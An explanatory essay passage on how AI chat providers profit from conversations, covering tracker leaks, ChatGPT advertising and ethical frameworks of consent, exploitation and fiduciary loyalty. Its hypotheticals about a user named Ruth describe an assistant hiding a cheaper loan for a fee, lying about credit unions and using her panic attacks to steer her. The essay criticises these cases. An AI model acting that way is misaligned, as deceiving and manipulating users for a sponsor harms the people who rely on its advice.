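The strength of that defence depends on what such a policy tells users. Guillermo Suárez-Tangil, one of the IMDEA researchers, says in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) that the four assistants' policies mention advertising trackers but never clearly state that the assistants share actual conversations. Bekos and colleagues found a similar problem in the policies they read. Someone who agrees to let a company count page views may not realise that the page's title will summarise their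 prompt. OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its policy on 15 August, and Oliveira and colleagues leave open whether their work contributed to the change.

Two recent cases about Meta's trackers on other websites suggest that the sensitivity of the data will matter in court. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a federal judge in California let Facebook users sue as a group over health information that Meta allegedly collected from healthcare providers' websites. The judge did not decide whether Meta had broken the law. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that another suit, about data from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, failed because the drivers had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing. By that reasoning, a chat title about panic attacks would support a much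 stronger claim than a random chat identifier.

In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive requires a site to obtain consent before it uses tracking pixels or persistent identifiers, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for handling the personal data they collect. The IMDEA team reported its findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the UK in April. On 27 May, Spain's authority, the AEPD, cited the work and asked for the issue to go before a June meeting of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. This request is not a finding that any provider broke the law, and Cornelißen notes that the study does not report the outcome.

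### What providers can change

The simplest fix is to give every conversation the same page title, such as "Chat". The provider can still show descriptive titles in the list of past chats, but some trackers also record the text of whatever the user clicks. On Manus, one captured a chat's title when the user selected it from the sidebar. The provider would therefore also need to hide the listed titles from trackers and remove chat identifiers from the addresses it reports.

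Jazlan and colleagues recommend keeping session replay off pages where people are logged in and chatting, or at least masking prompts, replies and account details. They also suggest sending outside services only what they need. Genspark, for example, sent Google Maps the user's whole prompt to display a map, when coordinates would have been enough.

Providers should test these changes by using the site as a customer would, because a check that ends after one prompt could miss leaks that begin when the user opens an old chat. They can also leave outside trackers off chat pages. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, contacted no outside companies in the April test.

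Bekos and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers that were collecting conversation data in their tests. TheLawGPT changed a tracker's settings after the researchers reported its leak. Four other services passed the report to the relevant teams, and two acknowledged receiving it. The IMDEA team contacted xAI in April but had not received a reply, and Grok's chat links were still public on 10 September. Removing a tracker stops future leaks but does not erase the titles and email addresses the tracking company has already received.

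## How conversations are turned into revenue

When a provider's website passes chat titles to Meta, the provider gets a tool for measuring its own advertising in return, and usually no money. This is one kind of data commodification, because the provider trades users' data for something useful to its business. The data can include prompts, replies, titles, files and memories, as well as whatever a provider infers from them.

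Charging for an assistant does not by itself commodify anyone's data. If Ruth paid $20 a month and the provider used her message about the loan only to answer her, she would be buying a service that needs the message, just as an accountant needs her financial details. Her message becomes a commodity when the provider also uses it for another commercial purpose.

### Four ways to profit from a chat

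| Form | What happens to Ruth's conversation | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Selling data | The provider gives a lender a list of users who have mentioned debts, including Ruth | The lender, for the list |
| Selling access | The provider keeps the conversation and shows her a lender's advertisement | The lender, for a view or a click |
| Improving the product | The provider trains its next model on the conversation | Customers of the next model |
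| Using intimacy to draw out disclosure | A warm, human-like assistant asks how she is coping, and she describes her panic attacks | Nobody yet, but the provider has more data to use |

A company can promise never to sell users' data and still use it to sell advertising. OpenAI makes this promise on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* and adds that advertisers never see conversations. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, a blog post from the day after the advertising began, Battelle (2026) paraphrased the company's pledges as "we will lease it in aggregate and target you personally".

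A lender that buys Ruth's details can keep them, resell them and phone her, whereas one that buys only access to her learns nothing about her unless she responds. The provider also has a commercial reason to guard the data, because a lender that had it would not need to pay for access again. But the provider can charge more for access if it knows more about her.

"Selling" can also have a broader legal meaning than users expect. California's privacy law treats handing over personal data for any valuable benefit as a sale, even if no money changes hands. On another help page, OpenAI says it shares some user information with selected partners to advertise itself on other companies' sites, for example by promoting the Pro plan to Free plan users.

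The monetary value of chats for improving a product is harder to estimate. One message about a loan adds almost nothing to a model, but a provider can learn from millions of messages where its answers fail. OpenAI trains by default on consumers' chats but not on business customers', so free users help build a product that businesses buy with stronger privacy terms.

### Behavioural surplus

The best-known theory of this kind of business comes from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). A search engine needs some of the data people leave behind online to improve its service, for instance by learning from misspelt queries. Zuboff calls the rest "behavioural surplus", which the firm uses to predict what people will do, and it sells these predictions to other businesses. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (Olof-Ors and Smit, 2025) explains that the firm wants more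 data because accurate predictions earn more, and that it can shape users' behaviour as well as predict it because it controls what they see.

The theory fits an assistant that uses a chat about panic attacks to choose an advertisement months later, but it does not apply well to subscriptions because a subscriber's payment does not depend on selling predictions to anyone else.

Assistants also blur the line between necessary data and surplus. An assistant needs Ruth's whole message to answer her, so the provider can match an advertisement to its subject without collecting more data. Only the use of the message for advertising is surplus. Zuboff's definition of surplus excludes data used to improve a service, but providers profit from that data too, because they sell the improved model. A theory built around advertising misses this source of profit, which would remain even if every assistant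 dropped its advertisements.

### ChatGPT's advertising in 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the US on 9 February 2026, at first for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. A few weeks earlier, Senator Ed Markey had objected in a letter to the use of intimate conversations for targeted advertising (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. From 5 May any American business could buy advertisements directly, and on 24 August they began appearing in 31 European markets, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that by the end of August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. The rate reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, but that figure extrapolates from a shopping peak. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before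 the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

Advertisements in ChatGPT normally appear below a reply. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announces a test in which they also appear while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI does not show advertisements in temporary chats or on accounts it believes belong to people under 18. To estimate age, its software considers when people use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss, so keeping advertisements away from children involves profiling adults too.

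*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that advertisers write "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant, and cannot buy exact keywords. A language model interprets what the user wants over several turns before an auction takes place. The marketing-software firm SE Ranking found that about one advertisement in seven was effectively unrelated to the prompt, according to Search Engine Land. The share was 2.6% for questions about pets, but more than half for questions about relationships and for those about news and politics. A question about newspaper subscriptions produced an advertisement for an electricity supplier.

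OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI uses a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In a common version of this type of auction, software scores each bid by multiplying it by the predicted chance of a click. Suppose a user asks for a week of quick dinners. A grocer bids $5 with a 2% chance of a click, for a score of 0.10, and a meal-kit company bids $3 with a 4% chance, for a score of 0.12. The meal-kit company wins despite its lower bid and pays only what it needed to match the grocer's score, $2.50 a click.

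Information about the user is valuable because it can raise the chance of a click. At $2.50 a click, showing the meal-kit advertisement 1,000 times would earn OpenAI about $100. If past chats helped the system choose an advertisement with a 6% chance of being clicked, at the same price per click, 1,000 views would earn $150.

### Whether past chats select advertisements

Reports disagree about which data OpenAI uses to select advertisements, partly because the answer depends on a user's settings and location. When the advertisements launched, OpenAI listed past chats among the data it matched with them. According to OpenAI's help page as of 23 October 2026, the system may draw on past chats, memories and previous responses to advertisements if the user has personalisation turned on. A separate setting controls the use of past chats and memory.

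Users who turn personalisation off still see advertisements, but these are based on the current chat and basic context, which Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* identifies as general location and device type. As of October, OpenAI did not offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Users elsewhere can delete the data OpenAI holds for advertising, though it may take up to 30 days to be removed from its servers.

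### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, exclude advertisements from conversations that reveal a real person's vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, housing instability or serious financial hardship. They also exclude advertisements from conversations involving sensitive health topics, political persuasion or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

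Ruth's message about losing her job and owing rent should therefore carry no advertisement. But one could appear if she opened a new chat and asked only to compare personal loans, because OpenAI lets approved American lenders advertise them. It bans advertisements for debt settlement and credit repair. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four changes to these rules between March and August.

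A rule about where advertisements appear does not determine what information is used to choose them. OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive sensitive information, but its own system chooses the advertisement. It is less clear whether the excluded chat about rent could influence what Ruth sees beside a later question about furniture. Researchers could test this by setting up pairs of matching accounts, mentioning a hardship in only one of each pair, and then asking both the same neutral questions.

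### Uploaded lists and returning data

Advertisers can also target people they already know. A shop can upload its customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI matches them with ChatGPT accounts. The shop can then show a campaign only to those people, exclude them from it, or multiply its maximum bid for them by between 0.1 and 10.

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires a list to have at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can use it to restrict a campaign or change its bids. Since about the end of August, advertisers have been able to use smaller lists, but only to exclude people. PPC Land explains that targeting a short list would concentrate advertising on a handful of identifiable people, whereas excluding them only leaves them out. OpenAI also requires 25,000 users to remain after exclusions, which prevents an advertiser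 from isolating one person by targeting 25,001 people and excluding 25,000 of them.

The threshold limits how narrowly an advertiser can target people, but a large list can still group them by something private. The threshold also does not inform the people on the list. Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, calls the practice normal in advertising but doubts that most users who see an ad realise someone may have uploaded their phone number.

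OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks, but advertisers can learn more about individual users by attaching a tracking code to each link. If a travel company aimed one advertisement at conversations about honeymoons, it could infer that anyone who arrived through that link had probably been discussing a honeymoon. If that person then booked a trip, the company could connect the inference to a name. The inference could be wrong, because context hints guide which conversations an advertisement is matched to but don't guarantee the match.

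OpenAI also receives data from advertisers, who can install its tracking pixel on their websites to learn which advertisements lead to purchases. PPC Land reports that since 17 August, existing pixels have by default collected hashed customer details from website forms. OpenAI can therefore learn what some people do after they leave ChatGPT, much as Google and Meta learn what people do on chatbots' websites.

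### Meta, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Meta can profit from conversations with its AI assistant without putting advertisements in them. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with Meta AI to personalise posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking might then see advertisements for boots on Instagram. Meta excluded topics such as health, religion and politics, and the initial launch left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no official disclosure of paid placement inside Meta AI's answers, so an audit that only searched chats for advertisements would miss Meta's use of conversations to personalise advertisements elsewhere.

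Google places advertisements in its AI-generated search results, and these are concentrated in apparel and electronics, according to *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026). *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app. Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot since 2023, when the product was still called Bing Chat.

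Anthropic has made the strongest commitment against advertising. It says Claude will remain ad-free, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no unsolicited product placements. But it also trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, so conversations have commercial value even to a provider without advertisers.

### An audit of 3,602 advertisements

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the audit that found ChatGPT's advertisements separate from its answers, also provides some independent evidence about who sees them. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published it on 5 August 2026. According to Communicate Online, their 91 simulated accounts were designed to represent people of different incomes and racial groups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or about one advertisement for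 every 35 conversations. Retailers and information companies accounted for roughly 57%. The advertisements mostly promoted companies rather than particular products.

Accounts representing poorer people saw more advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so an extra $50,000 multiplied the odds by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If a poorer account had a 4% chance of seeing an advertisement in a given conversation, an account with $50,000 more income would have a chance of about 1.5%.

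This calculation assumes that each $1,000 has the same proportional effect at every income. It is also sensitive to rounding. A ratio reported as 0.98 could be anywhere from 0.975 to just under 0.985, which would give between 0.28 and 0.47 across a $50,000 difference in income. The effect would be substantial at either end of that range.

The result does not prove that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. The researchers based the accounts on neighbourhood statistics rather than on real users with known incomes. The accounts' conversations may have differed, or advertisers may have chosen particular areas or valued some audiences more highly. If discount retailers bid heavily on subjects that came up more often in the poorer accounts, those accounts would see more advertisements without anyone at OpenAI or the retailers considering income.

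A stronger test would send identical prompts at the same times from accounts that differ only in location. It would also need more accounts, because the 127,000 conversations came from only 91. The team found no statistically significant relationship with race but cautioned that the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

### Human-like design and disclosure

Olof-Ors and Smit argue that human-like design, such as avatars, personal pronouns and affectionate language, makes surveillance capitalism more profitable. People confide more in something that feels like a friend, and if they come to depend on it, they return more often and supply more data. The friendly character also distracts them from the company behind it. Users may become less willing to support regulation, because a rule that changes the chatbot would feel like interference in a relationship.

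Olof-Ors and Smit ran no experiment, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the claim about disclosure. In that trial, relationship-seeking chatbots made people more comfortable sharing personal information, which makes disclosure more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The evidence that warmth brings people back is weaker, because those chatbots' advantage in engagement mostly faded within the month.

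The claim about regulation rests mainly on one episode. When Replika removed erotic content in 2023, some users who considered their companion a soulmate compared the change to a lobotomy. Their reaction shows that attachment can make a software update feel like a personal loss. But they were angry about the company's decision, and some might have welcomed a law against changing companions without warning. Researchers could test the claim by giving people either a human-like or a plain assistant for a month, then asking whether they support particular rules.

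Olof-Ors and Smit also describe human-like presentation as an intentional way of influencing behaviour. Adding an avatar is certainly a deliberate choice, but emotional language can be a by-product of training on human conversations, as a 2024 review they cite points out. The commercial argument doesn't depend on proving intent, because a provider can profit from a trait it did not plan.

One proposal is to remove human-like features from AI assistants and ban the use of message content for targeted advertising. The ban would go further than OpenAI's restrictions in Europe, which still allow advertisements matched to the current chat, but it would not stop companies from using messages to train models.

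### What users get by paying

The main defence of advertising is that it gives people an assistant they could not otherwise afford. OpenAI says that advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which Ruth can hardly spare. Advertising raises far less from each person, since $2 billion a year divided among the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't subscribe is less than $2 each. The average for people who see advertisements is probably somewhat higher, because advertisements don't appear everywhere.

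Free users might lose access without advertising revenue, depending on how much it costs to serve them. ChatGPT had a free plan for more than three years before it carried advertisements, while investors and subscribers covered the cost. That does not show that free access could last without advertisements.

Another objection to the defence is that advertisers gain influence. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by dfewer for the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertising brings in a second customer with more money than the user, and that developers then start serving that customer. OpenAI's finances do not fit this description yet. Even at $5 a month each, its 100 million subscribers would bring in $6 billion a year, at least twice its advertising revenue. That could change, and advertising may already bring in more than subscriptions at a company with few subscribers.

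Users who turn off advertisements on the Free plan lose some tools, such as image generation, and can send fewer messages. Plus and Pro remove advertisements without those limits. The provider does not necessarily collect less data in either case.

In *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026) examined whether Instagram, Facebook and X collect less data from users who pay to avoid advertisements. Two researchers used the platforms with advertisements, paid for a month without them, and then returned to the free versions. At each stage they requested a copy of their data, as European law entitles them to do. Instagram removed four of the seven files that served only advertising, Facebook removed five of 12, and X removed none of six. All three platforms kept or continued to collect some data that they used only for advertising.

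The study shows that paying to remove advertisements does not necessarily end the data collection behind them. However, the study covered few accounts and no chatbots, and it counted files without measuring how much data each contained. Of 255 people surveyed, 69% thought platforms should collect less data from subscribers who see no advertisements, but only 17% expected them to.

The GDPR gives subscribers grounds to object if a company keeps holding their data after it stops showing them advertisements. Companies may collect personal data only for specified purposes, and only as much as those purposes require, so without advertising the company loses one justification for holding the data. It may still claim that it needs the data to personalise the service. Regulators have also questioned whether users consent freely when the alternative is a fee, and in 2025 the European Commission fined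 Meta over such an arrangement on Facebook and Instagram.

When someone subscribes to ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI stops using their chats to select advertisements within the service, but still uses them for training by default. Users can opt out of training on both the Free and Plus plans, so a subscriber who keeps the default setting gives OpenAI more material for its next model than a free user who opts out.

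## Consent, exploitation and loyalty as ethical tests

A subscriber who never changes the training setting has accepted the provider's terms and gets a useful assistant in return. The arrangement may still be unethical, because people can agree to something without having a real choice, and a deal can be unfair even when both sides benefit.

In 2021, the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar examined the complaints that online companies invade people's privacy, exploit them and manipulate them. They were writing about what they call automated influence, the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them to change their behaviour. Their examples were mostly advertisements, search results and social media feeds. Some of their conclusions change when the system is an assistant that people confide in.

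### Wrongs to a person and faults in a structure

Benn and Lazar distinguish interactional criticisms from structural ones. An interactional criticism concerns what one party does to another. If an assistant lies to a user about a credit union, the user has a complaint that doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks. A structural criticism concerns the combined effects of millions of exchanges, such as who ends up with power, knowledge and money. No single user has a right to a particular distribution of these, so a society has to decide together which one it wants.

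Benn and Lazar think that critics of online companies rely too heavily on interactional complaints, which concern how one party treats another. Manipulation is one of their examples. An advertisement that changes one mind in 1,000 poses little threat to any one viewer. Shown to ten million people, it changes 10,000 decisions and gives whoever controls it power over a population. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. They argue that an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs that person less when it is unlikely to work, because otherwise all ten million viewers would have almost as serious a complaint as someone whom a manipulator was nearly certain to control, which is implausible.

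That reasoning is less reassuring about assistants. In the bookshop experiment, the instruction to persuade led about 34 more shoppers in every 100 to pick a sponsored book. At those odds, each shopper has a substantial complaint of their own. Benn and Lazar also expected people to be harder to sway when more is at stake. The experiment could not test this because it used $7 novels.

### When sharing less makes no difference

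Benn and Lazar assume that consent changes what a company may do only if the person had a reasonable alternative. A user of an online service can share data freely, share as little as possible, or stay away. They argue that sharing as little as possible often isn't a reasonable alternative, even though it looks like one.

Suppose a company runs a service with a million users and wants to know which of them are short of money. 200,000 users share everything, including their income. The company trains a model on their records and finds that it can predict money trouble from a combination of login time, phone type and location. It can then apply the model to the other 800,000, since nobody can use the service without revealing those details. Say the model is right for 72% of the people who share everything and 70% of those who share the minimum. If one user switches to sharing the minimum, the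 model becomes two percentage points less accurate about her, and the company still has 199,999 people's full records to train it on. Her only effective protection is to give up the service. If she needs it for work, her consent does little to justify the profiling.

The one-in-five figure, which comes from earlier work by Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, concerns how many people a model has to learn from, not how much a type of phone reveals about its owner. If the data people can't avoid revealing predict very little, sharing less does protect them. For example, the browser assistants that Vekaria and colleagues audited remembered facts that a user had stated, but learned nothing measurable from pages that only hinted at them.

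The argument applies less well to what people tell an assistant directly. A model trained on other users' data could not infer that Ruth lost her job on Thursday. If she doesn't mention it, the provider probably won't know, but she won't get the advice about unemployment benefit that she came for. How far this trade-off undermines her consent depends on what other options she has late on a Sunday night, such as a private chat or an assistant with better terms.

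The argument applies much better to training. If Ruth opts out, the next model won't be trained on her words, but it can still learn from other users how people in financial trouble write, and recognise the same signs in her messages. She would be protected from that only if most other users opted out too. Benn and Lazar conclude that societies should set the rules for such data collectively rather than leave each person to negotiate alone.

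### Whether an inference can wrong someone

Benn and Lazar call a fact intrinsically sensitive if a person could reasonably want to keep it private for its own sake. Ruth's panic attacks are an obvious example. The time she logs on isn't intrinsically sensitive, but combined with other clues it could suggest that she isn't sleeping. They doubt that people have a strong claim to sole control over facts like log-on times, partly because the company's own service helped produce the record.

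Benn and Lazar also deny that anyone wrongs Ruth merely by drawing a justified conclusion from facts they lawfully know. A neighbour who sees her at home every weekday may conclude that she has lost her job. The neighbour does nothing wrong by working this out, though gossiping about it could be wrong. One could object that the neighbour can't help noticing, whereas a company can choose not to run the model, and a ban on running it would not restrict anyone's freedom of thought. Benn and Lazar answer that if the inference itself were wrong, the neighbour would be at least slightly in the wrong too.

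The best reply is their own argument, elsewhere in the paper, that people have a claim to some space free from observation, even if the observation does no damage. They compare such observation to cutting off some of a sleeping person's hair to benefit someone else, which is wrong even though the sleeper never notices and loses almost nothing. They object most of all to combining many records into a full picture of someone's life. A provider that works out Ruth's health, income and moods from months of chats is assembling such a picture, even if it received each chat lawfully. She also shared each fact to get an answer, so using it to build a profile breaks the terms on which she shared it.

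This reply supports limits on compiling inferences, keeping them and using them for other purposes. It doesn't make every inference wrong, because an assistant can't answer a frightened user well without recognising that they are frightened.

### Whether a free assistant exploits its users

On Benn and Lazar's definition, one party to an apparently voluntary agreement exploits the other by deliberately using an imbalance in knowledge, power or resources to get terms the other would never accept if the two were more evenly matched. The weaker party can still gain from the deal, so a free assistant may exploit its users even if they like it.

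Benn and Lazar compare the provider to a collector of a priceless jigsaw whose pieces belong to millions of people, with many duplicates of each piece. A collector who buys a full set and spends a fortune assembling it has not obviously cheated anyone out of a piece. Benn and Lazar reject the comparison to an art collector who buys a masterpiece cheaply from an owner who doesn't know its worth, because one person's data is worth almost nothing.

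The figures for ChatGPT support them. If the free assistant is worth $50 a year to Ruth, she gains far more than the about $2 the provider earns by showing her advertisements. Her chats also add very little to the next model.

The sponsored loan is different because both sides gain from it. Suppose that paying the rent on time is worth $600 to Ruth, because it saves her late fees and perhaps a move. The partner's loan costs her $410 in interest, so she is $190 better off than with no loan. But the credit union's loan would leave her $470 better off, and she would be unlikely to choose the partner's if she knew about both. If the assistant conceals the credit union's loan to earn its $60 fee, it exploits her even though she still gains from the partner's loan.

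Philosophers disagree about what a fair split would be. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) describes two standards. Alan Wertheimer compares the deal with what an ideal market would produce. Angela Ballantyne holds that when one party is badly off, that party should receive the largest share of the gains. Suppose it costs a lender $100 to make the loan, so there is $500 to divide between Ruth and the other side. If she pays $410 in interest, she gets 38% of the $500, which fails both standards. If she pays $330, she gets $270, or 54%. That satisfies Ballantyne's standard if "largest share" means more than half, but not Wertheimer's, because competition would push the price down towards $100.

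Loneliness can create a similar imbalance. *Cruel Companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that AI companions turn intimacy into a commodity, because users form deep attachments to products that cannot offer a reciprocal relationship. Therapists also profit from people's needs, so that alone does not make a deal exploitative. The charge is more convincing when the provider uses the attachment to get terms that are worse for the user, for instance by having the companion plead with a user who tries to cancel.

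Benn and Lazar find the exploitation charge most plausible when it concerns users as a group. Together, users supply something extremely valuable, but companies decide how to use it because users cannot bargain as a group. If the people who use ChatGPT without subscribing negotiated a tenth of its advertising revenue, they would each get only about 18 cents a year. They would gain more from a say over the rules, such as a requirement that providers ask before training on their chats.

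### Helping people towards what they value

The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, judges how people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be. Owning a book is little use to someone who can't read. London and Heidari turn this approach into a formal test for AI systems. They write

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for a person's resources, c for personal characteristics such as health and skills, and s for social conditions. The function f is the way the person uses these, and b is the resulting way of living. Everything a person could achieve by choosing among the available resources and uses forms the set Q. Within it lies a smaller set, Q*, of lives that meet a basic minimum in areas such as health, practical reasoning and control over one's surroundings.

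A further function, v, rates each way of living against the person's considered goals. It gives a separate rating for each goal, because London and Heidari don't want to assume that people can trade off everything in their lives on a single scale. They distinguish v from u, the passing preferences people sometimes act on. The set M contains the best lives available, those that no alternative beats on one goal while matching them on the rest.

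They set two conditions that any acceptable interaction must meet. The basic-minimum condition requires that at least one decent life remains open to the person. The life-plan condition requires that, for every life in M, the person can still reach one that is at least as good by their own standards.

Suppose that Ruth has two goals: to keep her flat and to save for a nursing course.

| Option | Keeping the flat (0–10) | Saving for the course (0–10) |
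|---|---|---|
| Credit union loan | 8 | 6 |
| Partner's loan | 8 | 4 |
| No loan | 3 | 7 |

The partner's loan is not in M, because the credit union's loan is just as good for the flat and better for the course. Suppose the assistant falsely tells her that credit unions don't lend to people who are out of work. London and Heidari count information as a resource, so the lie makes the credit union's loan unavailable to her. Neither remaining option matches 8 and 6, so the assistant has broken the life-plan condition. It probably hasn't broken the basic-minimum condition, since she can still keep her home.

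The formal test works less well for the reply that uses her panic attacks. If the assistant lists both loans accurately and then frightens her into choosing the partner's, all her options remain open and her set of possible lives looks unchanged. London and Heidari can object that she is choosing by u rather than v, which they call a breakdown in agency when the choice is momentous. But this objection relies on their account of how people choose, not on the two conditions. They present the conditions as necessary rather than sufficient, so an interaction can meet both and still be wrong.

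Their contrast between assistance and exploitation fits this case better. Someone who assists Ruth supports an option because it matters to her, while someone who exploits her steers her towards an option because it pays, whether or not it helps her plans. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing her goals while keeping the fee fixed, then checking whether the recommendation changes.

An assistant with good intentions can also fail Ruth. London and Heidari allow someone to override a competent adult's choice only if they know what the adult would want, the adult lacks a relevant fact, there is no way to tell the adult that fact, and the intervention is proportionate. They adapt an example in which a friend pulls a distracted passenger off the wrong train just before it leaves. An assistant that hid the 36% loan to protect Ruth would not meet these conditions, because it could tell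 her the rate.

The main difficulty is finding out what v is. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply at the time, which is closer to u. London and Heidari do not intend developers to automate their test, and warn that a system acting on a wrong guess about someone's values would restrict that person's freedom without benefiting them.

### Duties of loyalty

Patients can't check most of what a doctor recommends, so the law treats the doctor as a fiduciary. A fiduciary has to exercise judgement in another person's interests because that person depends on it and can't easily supervise it. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending this idea to companies such as Facebook and Google, which would be "information fiduciaries" with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users.

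In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog aim their version of the duty at self-dealing, in which a company uses people's trust for its own gain. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* explains that they regard consent as a failed safeguard, partly because one person's decision about a privacy policy can't take account of harm to society. They want the law to presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company shows otherwise. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) adds specific rules for five areas, including personalisation and attempts to influence people.

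Under the presumption, the provider would have to show that the $60 fee had no effect on the advice. Otherwise, Ruth would have to prove that it did, which she can't do because she can't see the system prompt or the ranking software.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes the underlying problem, in which users trust an agent that appears supportive but pursues goals that conflict with theirs. The harms it lists include covert advertising and surveillance. A friendly reply doesn't show that an assistant is loyal, since a disloyal one could write the same reply.

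*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that providers of assistants have fiduciary duties. Providers control the model, its memory and its personality, and users can't verify that these serve their interests. Users also come to rely on the assistant as they confide in it. Lange argues that a fiduciary duty also requires an undertaking to act in the other person's interests, since employers have power over their staff without being fiduciaries. A provider gives this undertaking when it designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned, and a disclaimer in the small print doesn't cancel it. The provider of a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and filled with personal details would qualify as a fiduciary. The provider of Ruth's assistant probably does, since she discussed her panic attacks with it in the spring, but the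 provider of a search tool she used once probably would not.

A provider breaches the duty of loyalty when a conflict of interest shapes its judgement, even if nobody is harmed. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests a client's money in a business from which the trustee profits. This is a breach even if the investment does well, because the client was entitled to a judgement free of the trustee's own interest.

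According to Lange, the provider has to eliminate such a conflict if it can, otherwise keep it from affecting decisions, and if neither is possible, stop the activity. The lender's fee is easy to eliminate because the provider can refuse it. A financial incentive to keep users talking is harder to deal with because it can shape the model through training. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, and letting outsiders review the training. If such measures don't work, the provider would have to stop training on engagement.

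Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, discusses a case very like Ruth's, in which a user asks about small-business loans on a platform that has taken money from payday lenders. A loyal assistant would have to disclose the money. Erickson notes that chatbots currently owe users no fiduciary duty, and would place the duty on the companies behind them. This answers the objection that a tool can't be loyal. But disclosure may not be enough, since most people who were shown labels in the bookshop experiment still chose a sponsored book. Erickson also allows for eliminating a conflict or refusing to answer, which seem safer when the sponsored product is an expensive loan.

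### Whether a company can serve users and shareholders

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against Balkin's proposal. In *Symposium*, a summary of their essay, they point out that the directors of a listed company already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Serving Facebook's users well often hurts its investors, and the company has little reason to put users first as long as advertisers are its only paying customers.

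*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) defends the proposal against this charge. One answer is that a duty to shareholders has never entitled directors to break the law for profit. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to pursue profit within it, as they do within safety rules. Listed companies also own investment firms that owe fiduciary duties to their clients. These points answer the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible, but a company whose income depends on advertising would still have an incentive to look for the least demanding reading of its duty.

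Khan and Pozen's other objections are weaker against assistants than against Facebook. They argue that a social network, unlike a doctor, provides no individual expert judgement and doesn't need its users' intimate data to connect them. An assistant advises people individually and often needs sensitive facts to do so. ChatGPT also has subscribers, so advertisers are not its only paying customers. Lange limits the duty to long-term use of assistants, partly to avoid the objections to covering every online platform.

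Khan and Pozen's structural objection still applies. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they fear that talk of loyalty makes people complacent about companies' market power and distracts from stronger regulation. An assistant that gave every user loyal advice could still dominate its market. Lange accepts that fiduciary duties should accompany competition policy rather than replace it.

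Loyalty can also conflict with privacy. Lange argues that the duty of care requires a provider to look for harms that users can't notice themselves, such as a delusion that grows over months of agreeable replies. A provider that could have detected the pattern and didn't look would be in breach. But finding such patterns requires analysing intimate conversations, which Lange acknowledges gives the provider more power over users. Studying grouped summaries, as Sharma and colleagues did, would reduce the intrusion but would not identify which user needs help.

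### Where the tests disagree about the loan

All the tests condemn an assistant that hides the cheaper loan to earn a fee. They disagree when the details change.

| What happens to Ruth | Consent | Exploitation | Capability approach | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant hides the fee and the credit union, and she takes the 36% loan | Wrong: she didn't know what she was agreeing to | Wrong: she would reject these terms if she knew the alternative | Wrong: she loses an option that serves her goals better | Wrong |
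| The assistant favours the partner for the fee, but the partner happens to be cheapest | Doubtful: she never agreed to paid advice | Acceptable: she would take this loan anyway | Meets both conditions | Wrong: the fee decided the advice |
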